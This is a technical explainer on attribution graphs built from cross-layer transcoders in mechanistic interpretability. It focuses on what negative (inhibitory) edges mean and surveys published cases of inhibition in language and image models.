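# Inhibitory edges in attribution graphs built from cross-layer transcoders

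## How an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at one output on one prompt. Its nodes represent pieces of the model's internal activity, most of them interpretable units called features, and each edge has a number for how much one node raised or lowered another. The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. Anthropic published it in March 2025 in two papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic production model from October 2024.

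Edges with negative weights show where one part of the model inhibits another. A reader who follows only the positive edges sees what pushed the model toward its answer but misses what kept it from giving a different one. Sometimes inhibition explains most of the model's behavior. For example, Ameisen and colleagues describe a circuit in which features for well-known people and things suppress "can't answer" features, so whether the model answers at all depends on features that ended up inactive.

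### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, word fragments, special characters) and turns each one into a vector, its embedding. The vector at each token position then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream, a term from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). For layer $l$ and position $t$, the update runs in two halves:

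$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\big)$$

Attribution depends on the fact that components only add to the stream, so the stream at any point equals the sum of everything earlier components wrote into it. At the last layer, the model compares the stream with an "unembedding" vector for each token in its vocabulary. The resulting score, called the logit, determines how probable that token is as the next one.

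The $\text{attn}$ terms are attention heads, which move information between positions. A head's QK (query-key) circuit produces the attention pattern, which is how much weight the head gives to each position it can attend to. Its OV (output-value) circuit determines what the head carries over from those positions. The OV circuit is a matrix multiplication, so it is linear, and doubling its input doubles its output. The QK circuit is nonlinear because it multiplies the content of one position by the content of another and then converts the results into weights that sum to one.

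The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the result.

Normalization is another nonlinearity. Before a layer uses the residual stream, a normalization step divides the stream by a measure of its size, called the normalization denominator. Everything in the stream contributes to that size, so a component that writes a very large vector shrinks the share of every other component without acting on any of them directly.

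### Why features instead of neurons

Neurons make poor nodes for an attribution graph because most are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so must spread each concept across many of them. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) add in *circuit-tracer* that it is hard to tell when a neuron is really firing, because neurons are rarely at zero.

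Researchers re-express the model's dense activity in a much larger set of units called features, often 32 times as many or more, nearly all of which are zero at any moment. They train the features to be sparse in the hope that each will respond to one recognizable thing, and they label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

The sparse autoencoder, the best-known tool for finding features, reconstructs the same activations it takes in. This works well for describing what a model represents at some point, but less well for tracing how one feature leads to another, because the path between them still runs through an MLP full of polysemantic neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which an experiment on one input finds that a feature for Polish last names, located before the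 MLP, helps to activate a feature after it. The experiment doesn't show whether English last names would do the same on another input, or whether the Polish feature could fire while the later one stays inactive, because the MLP's response changes with the input.

Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders, which others had proposed but not explored. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. Its features replace the MLP's nonlinear step, so influence doesn't have to be traced through that step. The influence of one feature on a later one is then the product of two factors: the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the prompt, and a fixed number that depends only on the weights. They worked this out for features at the same position and for influence through the OV circuits of attention heads. Transcoder features were also about as interpretable as sparse autoencoder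 features. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder.

### The cross-layer transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues kept the core of this approach but changed the transcoder. Their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has a set of features for each layer. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at its layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

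Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$. The feature activations there are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big)$$

Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ belongs to one feature and gives the direction in the residual stream to which that feature responds. The dot product of this row with the residual stream is the feature's pre-activation. JumpReLU leaves the pre-activation unchanged if it is above a threshold, which is zero or higher, and otherwise sets it to zero. An activation is therefore never negative, even when its pre-activation is.

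The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ sums over the features of that layer and of every layer before it:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

A feature at layer 3 of an 18-layer model has sixteen decoder vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 18, and these vectors may differ. Some implementations also add learned constants called biases. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) puts one inside the threshold function and another in the reconstruction.

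Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only the encoders and decoders, to minimize the sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell} \big\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\big\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

The reconstruction loss trains the CLT to reproduce the true MLP outputs $y^{\ell}$ at every layer. The sparsity loss penalizes each active feature, in proportion to the coefficient $\lambda$. It includes $\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|$, the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors concatenated, so the CLT cannot avoid the penalty by pairing tiny activations with huge decoders. Because the hyperbolic tangent levels off at one, a strongly active feature adds little more to the loss than a moderately active one. The penalty therefore comes closer to counting active features than the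 one Dunefsky and colleagues used, which is proportional to activation.

Anthropic trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model, which the paper calls 18L, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the largest versions, an average of 88 features were active per token for 18L and 235 for Haiku, so almost all features are inactive on any given prompt.

A per-layer transcoder has the same kind of encoder as a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), but it has a single decoder, which contributes only to the MLP output of its own layer. When a model amplifies the same information across many layers, per-layer transcoders need a separate feature at each layer. A CLT can represent that information with one feature, which makes paths in the graph shorter.

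### From the replacement model to the local replacement model

In the replacement model, a trained CLT's reconstruction replaces the MLP output at every layer. Everything else, including attention, runs as it does in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this with 18L on ordinary text, using cases where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With the largest CLT, the two models agreed on the most likely next token half the time. That is a lot for a model with no MLPs, but the match is much too loose for explaining one particular output, because errors in early layers feed into later ones and grow.

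The local replacement model fixes the mismatch for one prompt at a time. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, lay out the procedure most plainly:

1. Put the transcoders in place of the MLPs and add the errors back. At each layer and position, the error term is the MLP's true output on this prompt minus the transcoder's reconstruction. The two together equal the true output exactly.
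2. Freeze the attention patterns. The weights that each head gave to each position in the original run become constants. The OV circuits stay in the computation, so information still flows between positions, but nothing in the model can now alter where a head attends.
3. Freeze the normalization denominators at their values from the same run. Dividing by the size of the stream becomes dividing by a known number.

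The result is "local" because all of these constants belong to the one prompt. On a different prompt they would simply be wrong.

The remaining computation is almost entirely linear. When an active feature directly affects a later one, its decoders add vectors to the residual stream. An attention head may carry those vectors to another position, multiplying them by a fixed matrix and a fixed attention weight, and normalization divides them by a fixed number. The later feature's encoder then takes a weighted sum of what arrives. The MLPs, which would have made this path nonlinear, have been replaced, so the later feature's pre-activation is a sum of separate contributions. The only nonlinear step is JumpReLU, which compares that sum with the threshold. This is why the edge weights are exact for the local replacement model, whereas earlier gradient-based methods gave estimates.

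Every activation and every logit in this model matches the original because the error terms make up any difference. The match is therefore not evidence that the two models compute their outputs in the same way. A transcoder with random weights would match just as exactly, and even a transcoder with no error on its training data could have learned a different function from the MLP's that happens to agree on that data. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. A more informative test is to perturb both models in the same way and check whether they respond alike. Ameisen and colleagues call this property mechanistic faithfulness. Until someone has run such a test, a graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and Lindsey and colleagues present their graphs that way.

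### The nodes

The attribution graph records the direct linear effects inside the local replacement model. It has four types of node.

| Node | What it stands for | Sends edges | Receives edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | One token of the prompt | Yes | No |
| Feature | One active feature at one token position | Yes | Yes |
| Error | What the transcoder missed in one layer's MLP output at one position | Yes | No |
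| Logit | One candidate for the next token | No | Yes |

A feature that is active at three positions gives three nodes, and by default a feature that is active nowhere gives none. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the error terms are constants in the graph, even though they have causes in the original model. Hanna and Ameisen include logit nodes for only the most likely tokens, taking as many as are needed to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. They also subtract the average unembedding vector from each token's own, so an edge into a logit node measures the effect on that token's logit relative to the average logit.

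The software computes the edges by working backward from each feature and logit node, one at a time, to every node that fed into it. An edge's weight is the source's activation times its linear weight onto the target. Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph to its most influential part before reading it.

Researchers then usually group features with similar roles by hand into "supernodes". For example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model correctly answered "Austin". In the graph, a "Dallas" supernode promotes a "Texas" supernode, and a "capital" supernode promotes a supernode for saying the name of a capital. Both routes lead to a "say Austin" supernode. A shortcut also runs from "Dallas" to "say Austin" without passing through "Texas". This example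 is one of the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Software for making the graphs

Anthropic keeps its own CLTs private, but in May 2025 it released circuit-tracer, an open-source library that implements the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the library to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski of its fellowship program. Decode Research built a version that runs in a web browser on its site Neuronpedia. Given a model and ready-made transcoders, circuit-tracer computes the graph for a prompt, displays it for annotation, and lets the user set features to new values to see how the output changes.

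Many public graphs do not use CLTs, so it is worth checking the type of transcoder before reading one. The PyPI listing for *circuit-tracer* includes both CLTs and per-layer transcoders for Gemma-2 (2B) and Llama-3.2 (1B), and a CLT for GPT-OSS (20B). It includes only per-layer transcoders for the Qwen-3 models and for Gemma-3, which goes up to 27 billion parameters.

The library does not train transcoders, and training CLTs takes a lot of compute because they have so many decoders. CLT-Forge, from March 2026, is an open library for training them. Draye and colleagues used it to train a CLT with 65,536 features per layer on Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours, on one machine with eight H100 processors. CLT-Forge uses circuit-tracer to compute the graphs from the finished CLT, with attention patterns frozen as before. A month later, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit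 Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could also generate graphs with interpretable nodes for attention, so far only for Qwen3-1.7B.

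## What a negative edge means

A negative edge means only that the source directly lowered the target's value on one prompt. That value is the pre-activation if the target is a feature, or the logit if the target is a candidate next token.

### The edge weight

Ameisen and colleagues define the weight of an edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ as

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell\to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

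Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the change in the target's pre-activation per unit of source activation. The letters $\ell$ and $c$ stand for layers and token positions. Each term in the sum is the dot product of the target's encoder vector with one of the source's decoder vectors, after the matrix $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ has mapped that decoder vector to the target's layer and position. The sum has one term for each layer from the source's layer through the layer just before the target's. With a per-layer transcoder, it has only one term.

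The matrix is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives. It gives how much a small change in the residual stream at one place changes the residual stream at another. The triangle means the calculation holds MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators constant. The Jacobian is then a sum over all the routes a vector can take, some through the residual stream alone and others through attention heads.

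Because activations are never negative, an edge from a feature has the same sign as $w$. A negative $w$ means that the arriving vector points partly against the direction the target responds to. The sign depends on both the source feature and the target, so one feature can promote some targets and inhibit others, and there is no separate class of inhibitory features.

Embedding and error nodes have no activation to multiply by. Each contributes a fixed vector, and the edge weight is the dot product of that vector, multiplied by the Jacobian, with the target's encoder vector. These edges can also be positive or negative.

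### The inputs add up exactly

Everything between the sources and the target's threshold is linear, so the edges into a feature account for its whole pre-activation $h_t$, apart from a constant $b_t$ that collects any biases:

$$h_t = b_t + \sum_{s} A_{s\to t}$$

Ameisen and colleagues write that the pre-activation is the sum of the incoming edges, but their printed equation sums the weights $w$ without the activations. The written description is correct, because $w$ is an effect per unit of activation and has to be multiplied by the activation to give a contribution to the sum. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) also omit the activation from the attribution formula in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, although they computed their graphs with circuit-tracer, which includes it. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the consistent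 version, in which an attribution is activation times weight and the pre-activation is the sum of attributions.

The equations in Ameisen and colleagues' paper contain no biases, so $b_t$ is zero there, but many other transcoders have biases. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) works out the full accounting for an image generator, FLUX.1, using per-layer transcoders. It combines all the constants that reach a target into one "effective bias", including the target's own encoder bias, the decoder biases of earlier transcoders, and constant terms from attention and normalization. The edges then sum exactly to the pre-activation minus this effective bias. Putting the decoder biases into the error nodes would have given the same total, but Mazur and colleagues kept them separate so that an error node would represent only what the transcoder failed to capture.

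A bias shifts the feature's activation threshold. If $b_t$ is $-2$, the edges must sum to two units more than with no bias for the feature to activate. A negative bias suppresses the feature on every prompt, but no edge represents it, so a feature can be hard to activate even with no negative inputs in the graph.

The sum is exact only for the complete graph, because pruning removes some of the terms. In Mazur and colleagues' graphs, the default pruning left about a tenth of the edges and raised the average relative error of the sum by about 4 percentage points.

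### A worked example

In an invented example, a feature has a threshold of 1.0 and no bias. Three of its four inputs are +3.0, +0.8 and +0.1. The fourth comes from an inhibitor with an activation of 4 and a weight of −0.4, so its edge is −1.6. The inputs sum to 2.3. This is above the threshold, so JumpReLU leaves it unchanged and the feature fires at 2.3.

The table shows the effect of changing the inhibitor's activation while the other inputs stay as they are.

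| Inhibitor's activation | Weight of its edge | Target's pre-activation | Target's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 4 | −1.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 7 | −2.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 8 | −3.2 | 0.7 | 0 |

As long as the target stays active, the size of the edge weight equals the activation that the target loses. When the inhibitor's activation is 4, the target loses exactly 1.6. This stops being true at the threshold, which the target's pre-activation of 1.0 reaches when the inhibitor is at 7.25, and the target then drops abruptly to zero. At 8, the edge weight is −3.2, but the target loses its entire 3.9. At 20, the edge weight would be −8.0, and the target would still lose 3.9.

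Positive edges have the same limitation. Without the +3.0 input, the pre-activation would be −0.7 and the target would be silent, so its activation would fall by 2.3, not 3.0. An edge weight is the input's exact contribution to the pre-activation, but it equals the change in activation only while the target stays above its threshold. A default graph has no node for a silent target, so it has no edges to it.

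The example also shows that direct inhibition works by subtraction. At an activation of 4, the inhibitor subtracts 1.6 from the target's total input, whether the other inputs sum to 3.9 or 39. Strong enough inputs can therefore still activate the target, and the inhibitor cannot selectively cancel one of them.

Ameisen and colleagues derive a related limit in their study of addition. Suppose a feature receives inputs only from features for the two numbers in a sum, and it fires for 1+4 and 2+3. The same four inputs, paired differently, make up 1+3 and 2+4, so the two pairs of sums have equal total pre-activation. The feature must therefore also fire for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4. Negative edges from the number features can't prevent this, because the equality holds whatever the signs of the weights. The model needs intermediate features that respond to particular combinations of numbers,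 which Ameisen and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Effects that resemble a negative edge

A negative virtual weight produces a negative edge only on prompts where the source feature is active. The virtual weight between two features is the dot product of the target's encoder with the sum of the source's decoders at the layers in between, so it exists whether or not either feature ever activates. Because millions of features share one residual stream, nearly all of them have some connection. Ameisen and colleagues found large weights even between features that never activate together, which they call interference.

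Negative weights are harder to dismiss as interference than positive ones, since two features may never be active together precisely because one suppresses the other. Papers also differ in how they use the term "virtual weight". Mazur and colleagues and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* use it for $w$ itself, which includes routes through attention and so varies with the prompt.

An edge can also have a different sign from the source's total effect. Hanna and Ameisen define an edge as the effect of one node on another "unmediated by other nodes", whereas the total effect includes every path through other features. Suppose the inhibitor in the worked example is also the only thing keeping the +3.0 input active. If an experimenter switches it off and lets the rest of the model respond, the target loses both the −1.6 and the +3.0. The remaining 0.9 is below the threshold, so the target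 falls from 2.3 to zero. The graph is still correct, because the negative edge represents only the direct effect.

Conversely, a feature that excites an inhibitor of the target can lower the target's activation overall, even if its direct edge to the target is positive or it has no direct edge at all.

Edges into logit nodes raise another problem, because a lower logit does not always mean a lower probability. The model converts logits $z$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

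$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A token's probability depends on the other tokens' logits as well as its own. Suppose two tokens have equal logits and share nearly all the probability. A feature that subtracts 1 from the first logit and 3 from the second raises the first token's probability from 50% to 88%, even though it lowers that token's logit. If the feature adds those amounts instead, the first token's probability falls to 12%.

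Hanna and Ameisen subtract the average unembedding vector, which helps only in part. This removes shifts common to the whole vocabulary, which don't affect probabilities. But most tokens have almost no chance of coming next, so the average gives little information about the few likely ones. A better target is the difference between two logits, which Hanna and colleagues support in circuit-tracer. This difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities, so a negative edge into it means that the source directly lowers the first token's odds against the second.

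Finally, researchers also use "inhibit" for their own interventions on a model. In steering experiments, they set a feature's activation to a value they choose, often a negative one. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". When they reversed the sign of the features for each word, the features for saying that word's first letter weakened. They describe this as inhibiting the word features, but the result is evidence of positive edges from the word features to the letter features. Similarly, Hanna and colleagues took Spanish-language features in Gemma-2 (2B), which had been promoting Spanish, and set them to −2 times their original values. The model then continued a Spanish sentence in English.

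A negative activation never occurs when the model runs normally, and it reverses the sign of all the feature's outgoing effects. Steering the inhibitor in the worked example from 4 to −4 would make it add 1.6 to the target instead of subtracting 1.6, and the target would fire at 5.5.

### A study with the opposite sign convention

Confusing inhibiting a source with being inhibited by it can affect a paper's headline result. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on gene activity data from individual cells. It ablated (removed) one sparse autoencoder feature at a time and measured the change in features at later layers. If ablating the source lowered the target, it gave the edge a negative sign and labeled it "inhibitory".

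The edges this definition calls inhibitory are excitatory in the usual sense, because if a target falls when its source is removed, the source had been supporting it. A corresponding direct effect in an attribution graph would have a positive weight. The definition classed 80.1% of the 52,116 edges in the main experiment as inhibitory, and the share ranged from 65.5% to 89.4% across four combinations of model, cell type and autoencoder training data. The paper's subtitle accordingly includes "Inhibitory Dominance". Yet Kendiukhov explains the large negative share by saying that later features depend on information in earlier ones, which is consistent with excitation. One of the paper's "inhibitory" examples is a DNA repair feature that drives a DNA damage response feature.

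The paper labels an edge "excitatory" when ablation raised the target. Kendiukhov attributes these edges to disinhibition, in which the ablation releases the target from suppression. These edges are inhibitory in the usual sense, and they make up between 10.6% and 34.5% of the total, so the results show mostly excitation.

Even with the labels swapped, these percentages cannot be compared with the share of negative edges in an attribution graph, because ablation measures a total effect through all later layers and the study counted only effects above thresholds for size and consistency.

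### Cancellation inside an edge

An edge from a CLT feature sums everything the feature writes between its own layer and the target's, and these contributions can have different signs. Suppose a feature at layer 3 affects one at layer 8, and its five decoders contribute +0.9, +0.4, −0.2, −1.2 and −0.3 to $w$. The total is −0.4, the weight of the inhibitor in the worked example. At an activation of 4, the graph would show an edge of −1.6, even though the source added 5.2 to the target and subtracted 6.8.

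The edge is still the correct net direct effect in the local replacement model, but it is misleading when used to predict what the feature does at particular layers. An experimenter who removed this feature's output only at layers 3 and 4 would see the target fall, as if the edge were positive. Ameisen and colleagues similarly warn that an intervention at a single layer covers only part of an edge. Because contributions from different layers can cancel, a weight close to zero is also weak evidence that two features are unrelated.

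In a per-layer transcoder, each feature has only one decoder, so an edge can't involve cancellation between decoders. The edge can still combine routes through different attention heads, and these routes can have opposite signs.

Merging nodes to simplify a graph can cause more cancellation. In Mazur and colleagues' study, a typical graph for an image feature has about 10,000 nodes, because the same feature may be active in many parts of the image. They merge the nodes for each feature into one and add up the edges. A feature that has a positive effect on the target in one part of the image and a negative effect in another then has only a small edge. They judged that this cancellation was not the main limitation for the targets they studied. They keep a map of where each feature was active, but it does not show the sign of the effect at each location. When Ameisen and colleagues group features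 into supernodes by hand, they try to combine only features whose effects on later nodes have the same sign.

### Two negative edges in a row

If feature A inhibits B, and B inhibits C, then A promotes C through B. With weights of −0.5 and −0.4, one more unit of A lowers B by 0.5, which raises C's pre-activation by 0.2. The sign of a path is the product of the signs of its edges, so a path with an even number of negative edges promotes its endpoint. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which presents a game-theoretic attribution method, contains a formal version of this rule. In its proof, each negative weight flips the path's sign.

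A feature with only negative outgoing edges may still support the model's answer if what it suppresses would have worked against that answer. Determining a feature's overall role requires following its paths to the output and tracking the signs, not just counting its negative edges.

The rule applies only while the middle feature is active. In the same proof, a path through an inactive neuron contributes zero. If A suppresses B completely, increasing A further has no additional effect on C through B. A default graph then omits B and both edges, so it doesn't show that A removed an inhibitor of C.

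### Whether the sign holds on other prompts

Each route from a source to a target has the same sign on every prompt. Along a route, only the source's activation, the attention weights and the normalization denominators vary with the prompt, and none of these can be negative. Training fixes the decoder vectors, encoder vectors and OV matrices. But an edge is a sum over routes, and the prompt changes how much each route contributes, so the edge's sign can differ between prompts.

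Ameisen and colleagues separate an edge's routes into two groups. The "residual-direct" part of the edge stays in the residual stream and equals the source's activation times the virtual weight, so its sign never changes. The "attention-direct" part goes through one or more attention heads. If the residual stream is the only route, as it is from a last-layer feature to a logit, the sign of the whole edge is fixed.

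An edge between two token positions can change sign from prompt to prompt, because the source reaches the target only through attention, and attention weights depend on the prompt. Suppose that two heads connect a pair of features, one contributing +1.0 to $w$ per unit of attention and the other −1.0. On one prompt their attention weights are 0.6 and 0.2, so $w$ is +0.4 and the source promotes the target. On another prompt they are 0.1 and 0.5, so $w$ is −0.4 and the source inhibits the target. An edge between two features at the same position can also change sign, since a head can attend to its own position and outweigh the residual part.

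Some figures on unstable signs exist for edge attribution patching, a different technique whose signs have another meaning. It scores each connection between whole components, such as attention heads and MLPs, by estimating how much the connection contributes to performance on a task. A negative score means that the connection hurts performance, which it could do by exciting a wrong answer without inhibiting anything.

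Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, computed these scores on ten samples of task data. In GPT-2, on a task about picking the right name to complete a sentence, 9.1% of edges scored positive on some samples and negative on others. In Qwen-2.5, on multiple-choice questions, 6.5% did. These figures can't be used to estimate how often edges change sign in attribution graphs. The scores are approximations averaged over many examples, so a change of sign may be noise, as Nikankin and colleagues suggest. In an attribution graph, the weight is an exact property of the local replacement model for one prompt, so if the sign differs on the next prompt, the direct effect in the replacement model has changed.

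Some of the instability in their study may not have been noise. They tried keeping only the edges whose scores were reliably positive or reliably negative. On validation data, this filter improved results for all six combinations of model and task when the goal was to find the connections that help performance. When the goal was to reproduce the model's full behavior, including its mistakes, the filter made results worse for four of the six. Some of the edges it removed may have mattered, although it also removed edges whose scores were merely small.

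## Negative edges onto features and outputs that stay active

An attribution graph shows inhibition directly when the source is active and the target is either a logit node or a feature that stays above its threshold. Researchers have published only a few such cases, mostly as side remarks in studies of other topics. The known-answer circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku is more famous, but it raises separate problems because it can turn its targets off completely.

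### Lowering a competing answer

Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and it predicted "basketball" with 65% confidence. One path in the graph runs from the words "plays" and "sport" to features for saying the name of a sport, which raise the logits for basketball, football and other sports. Another path runs from "Michael Jordan" to basketball features. Their positive edges raise the logit for "basketball", and their negative edges lower the one for "football".

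Lowering the "football" logit by 1 improves the odds of "basketball" against "football" exactly as much as raising the "basketball" logit by 1. Raising the "basketball" logit also improves its odds against every other token, which lowering the "football" logit does not do.

The interventions on this prompt mostly tested the positive edges. Suppressing either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features had a large effect on the output logit and a smaller effect on the other group, which is consistent with two parallel paths. Suppressing the basketball features also had a large effect on the logit. To test the negative edges, one would suppress the basketball features and check whether the football logit rises. A rise in football's probability would be weaker evidence, because it could come entirely from the drop in basketball's probability.

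The open model GPT-2 Small has features that make whole ranges of answers less likely. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on this model and computed a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". A sensible continuation is a two-digit number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had found that certain MLP neurons in GPT-2 Small together make years before the start year less likely and later years more likely.

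Goodfire took the 16 features with the largest attributions to each of the top ten logits. For each feature, it multiplied the feature's activation by the sum of its decoder vectors, then took the dot product of the result with the unembedding vector of every two-digit year. Apart from normalization and the subtraction of the average unembedding vector, each dot product is the part of the feature's edge to that year's logit that goes directly through the residual stream.

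Feature 407684 raises the logits for years above about 15 and strongly lowers those for earlier years. It tends to fire just before the largest number in a sequence, including in lists of prices and percentages, so it seems to represent something more general than dates. Feature 425104, the strongest input to the "18" logit, lowers years below about 12 and raises later ones. Feature 451291 mostly raises years above 39, but it also lowers some around 72 and 80, which has no obvious use in this task.

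The first two patterns hardly depend on the start year, which Goodfire found puzzling. Feature 425104 raises 62 even when the war began in 1790. The formula makes this unavoidable because the decoder and unembedding vectors are fixed, so a new start year can only rescale all of a feature's effects through its activation. No single feature can raise 62 for a war that began in 1711 and lower it for one that began in 1790. The model has to combine features that are active for different start years. Feature 461858, for example, is active only for start years from 6 to 14. It raises the years between 10 and about 30 and lowers later ones.

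Goodfire picked these features by hand for their clarity, and attributions alone cannot show how GPT-2 would behave without them. The graph would also show little of this suppression, because it has logit nodes only for likely tokens, and years before 1711 are unlikely to be among them. Goodfire saw the negative effects on early years because it calculated attributions for all the years. If inhibition makes an answer improbable enough, the graph will not include that answer or any of the negative edges into it.

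### Lowering the most likely answer

Some features inhibit the token the model is about to produce. In the late layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues often saw features that typically fire just before a certain token but have strong negative weights to that token's logit. On the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, one such feature lowered the logit for "Austin" while the "say Austin" features raised it. A similar feature lowered the logit for "rabbit" when the model was finishing a rhyming couplet with that word.

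A researcher who looked only at the texts that activate these features could easily mislabel them "say Austin" and "say rabbit", since they fire where those words come next. The sign of the edge to the logit distinguishes them from features that promote the word.

Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the features regulate the model's confidence. Suppose "Austin" has a probability of 99%. Subtracting 2 from its logit reduces this to 93%. "Austin" is still by far the most likely token, but the probability left for all other tokens grows about sevenfold. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so the subtraction lowers the average loss if "Austin" is wrong in more than about 3% of such cases. Features like these could therefore reduce an overconfident model's training loss.

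That calculation shows only that the explanation is plausible. Lindsey and colleagues are unsure exactly what the features do, why they are so common, and why they are prominent only in late layers. The "rabbit" feature raises the tokens "ra" and "bit" while lowering "rabbit", so it may instead shift probability from one way of splitting the word into tokens to another, which would leave the model just as confident about the word itself.

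OthelloGPT-small, a much smaller transformer with about 600,000 parameters, has features of the same kind. It predicts legal moves in Othello on a 6×6 board. One transcoder feature in its last MLP layer fires when a move to square A1 is legal, but the feature's decoder vector points almost exactly opposite to A1's unembedding vector, with a cosine similarity below −0.95. Several other squares have similar features, and these features never fire before the final move of a game.

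The exception for the final move fits the idea that the inhibitory features regulate confidence. In the middle of a game, several moves are usually legal and the model has to spread its probability among them, which it doesn't need to do at the end. The inhibitory features might help even out the probabilities of the legal moves. To do this, they would have to subtract more from moves with higher logits, because subtracting the same amount from every legal move would leave the odds among them unchanged.

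This is still a hypothesis, and the evidence differs from that in an attribution graph. The edges in the OthelloGPT graph come from dot products between fixed vectors and don't use activations from any particular game. They show the direction the feature writes in whenever it is active, but not how much it affects a given move.

### Lowering a feature that lowers the answer

Lindsey and colleagues also found a case of double inhibition, in which two negative edges in a row promote an answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the computation happens in features that respond to the same concept in many languages. Other features track the language of the prompt, including some that respond to an opening quotation mark in a particular language. These quote features help trigger the output features for the right language.

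The English-quote features, by contrast, have only a weak and mixed direct effect on the features for saying "large". Instead, they weaken features that make the word for "large" less likely in English and more likely in other languages. For example, the strongest negative edge from one English-quote feature goes to a feature that makes the word more likely in Romance languages such as French and less likely in other languages, especially English. Weakening that feature makes the English word more likely.

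This arrangement makes sense if English is the model's default output language, as Lindsey and colleagues conclude. The multilingual features for "large" often have stronger direct effects on the English words than on the equivalent words in other languages, so an English answer may need little extra support as long as the features for other languages don't override it.

The interventions support only part of this account. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the early language-detecting features with those for another language, the model still produced the opposite of "small", but in the new language. The early features therefore influence the output language. But the swap also added features for the new language, and these could have changed the output through positive edges alone. A more specific test would weaken only the English-quote features and check whether the features they suppress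 become more active. A default graph can include both negative edges only because the middle feature is partly suppressed and still fires.

### A suppressor feature in an image generator

The most direct experiment on a suppressing feature used the image generator FLUX.1, which processes the text prompt and the image in two streams that exchange information through attention. Instead of a CLT, Mazur and colleagues trained a separate per-layer transcoder for each stream in each of 16 layers.

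One of their graphs shows inhibition too weak to determine the result. When the prompt asks for a white stop sign, FLUX.1 often draws a red one. An image feature for red receives positive edges from text features that associate stop signs with red, and negative edges from features for the requested color. The positive edges outweigh the negative ones, so the red feature stays active.

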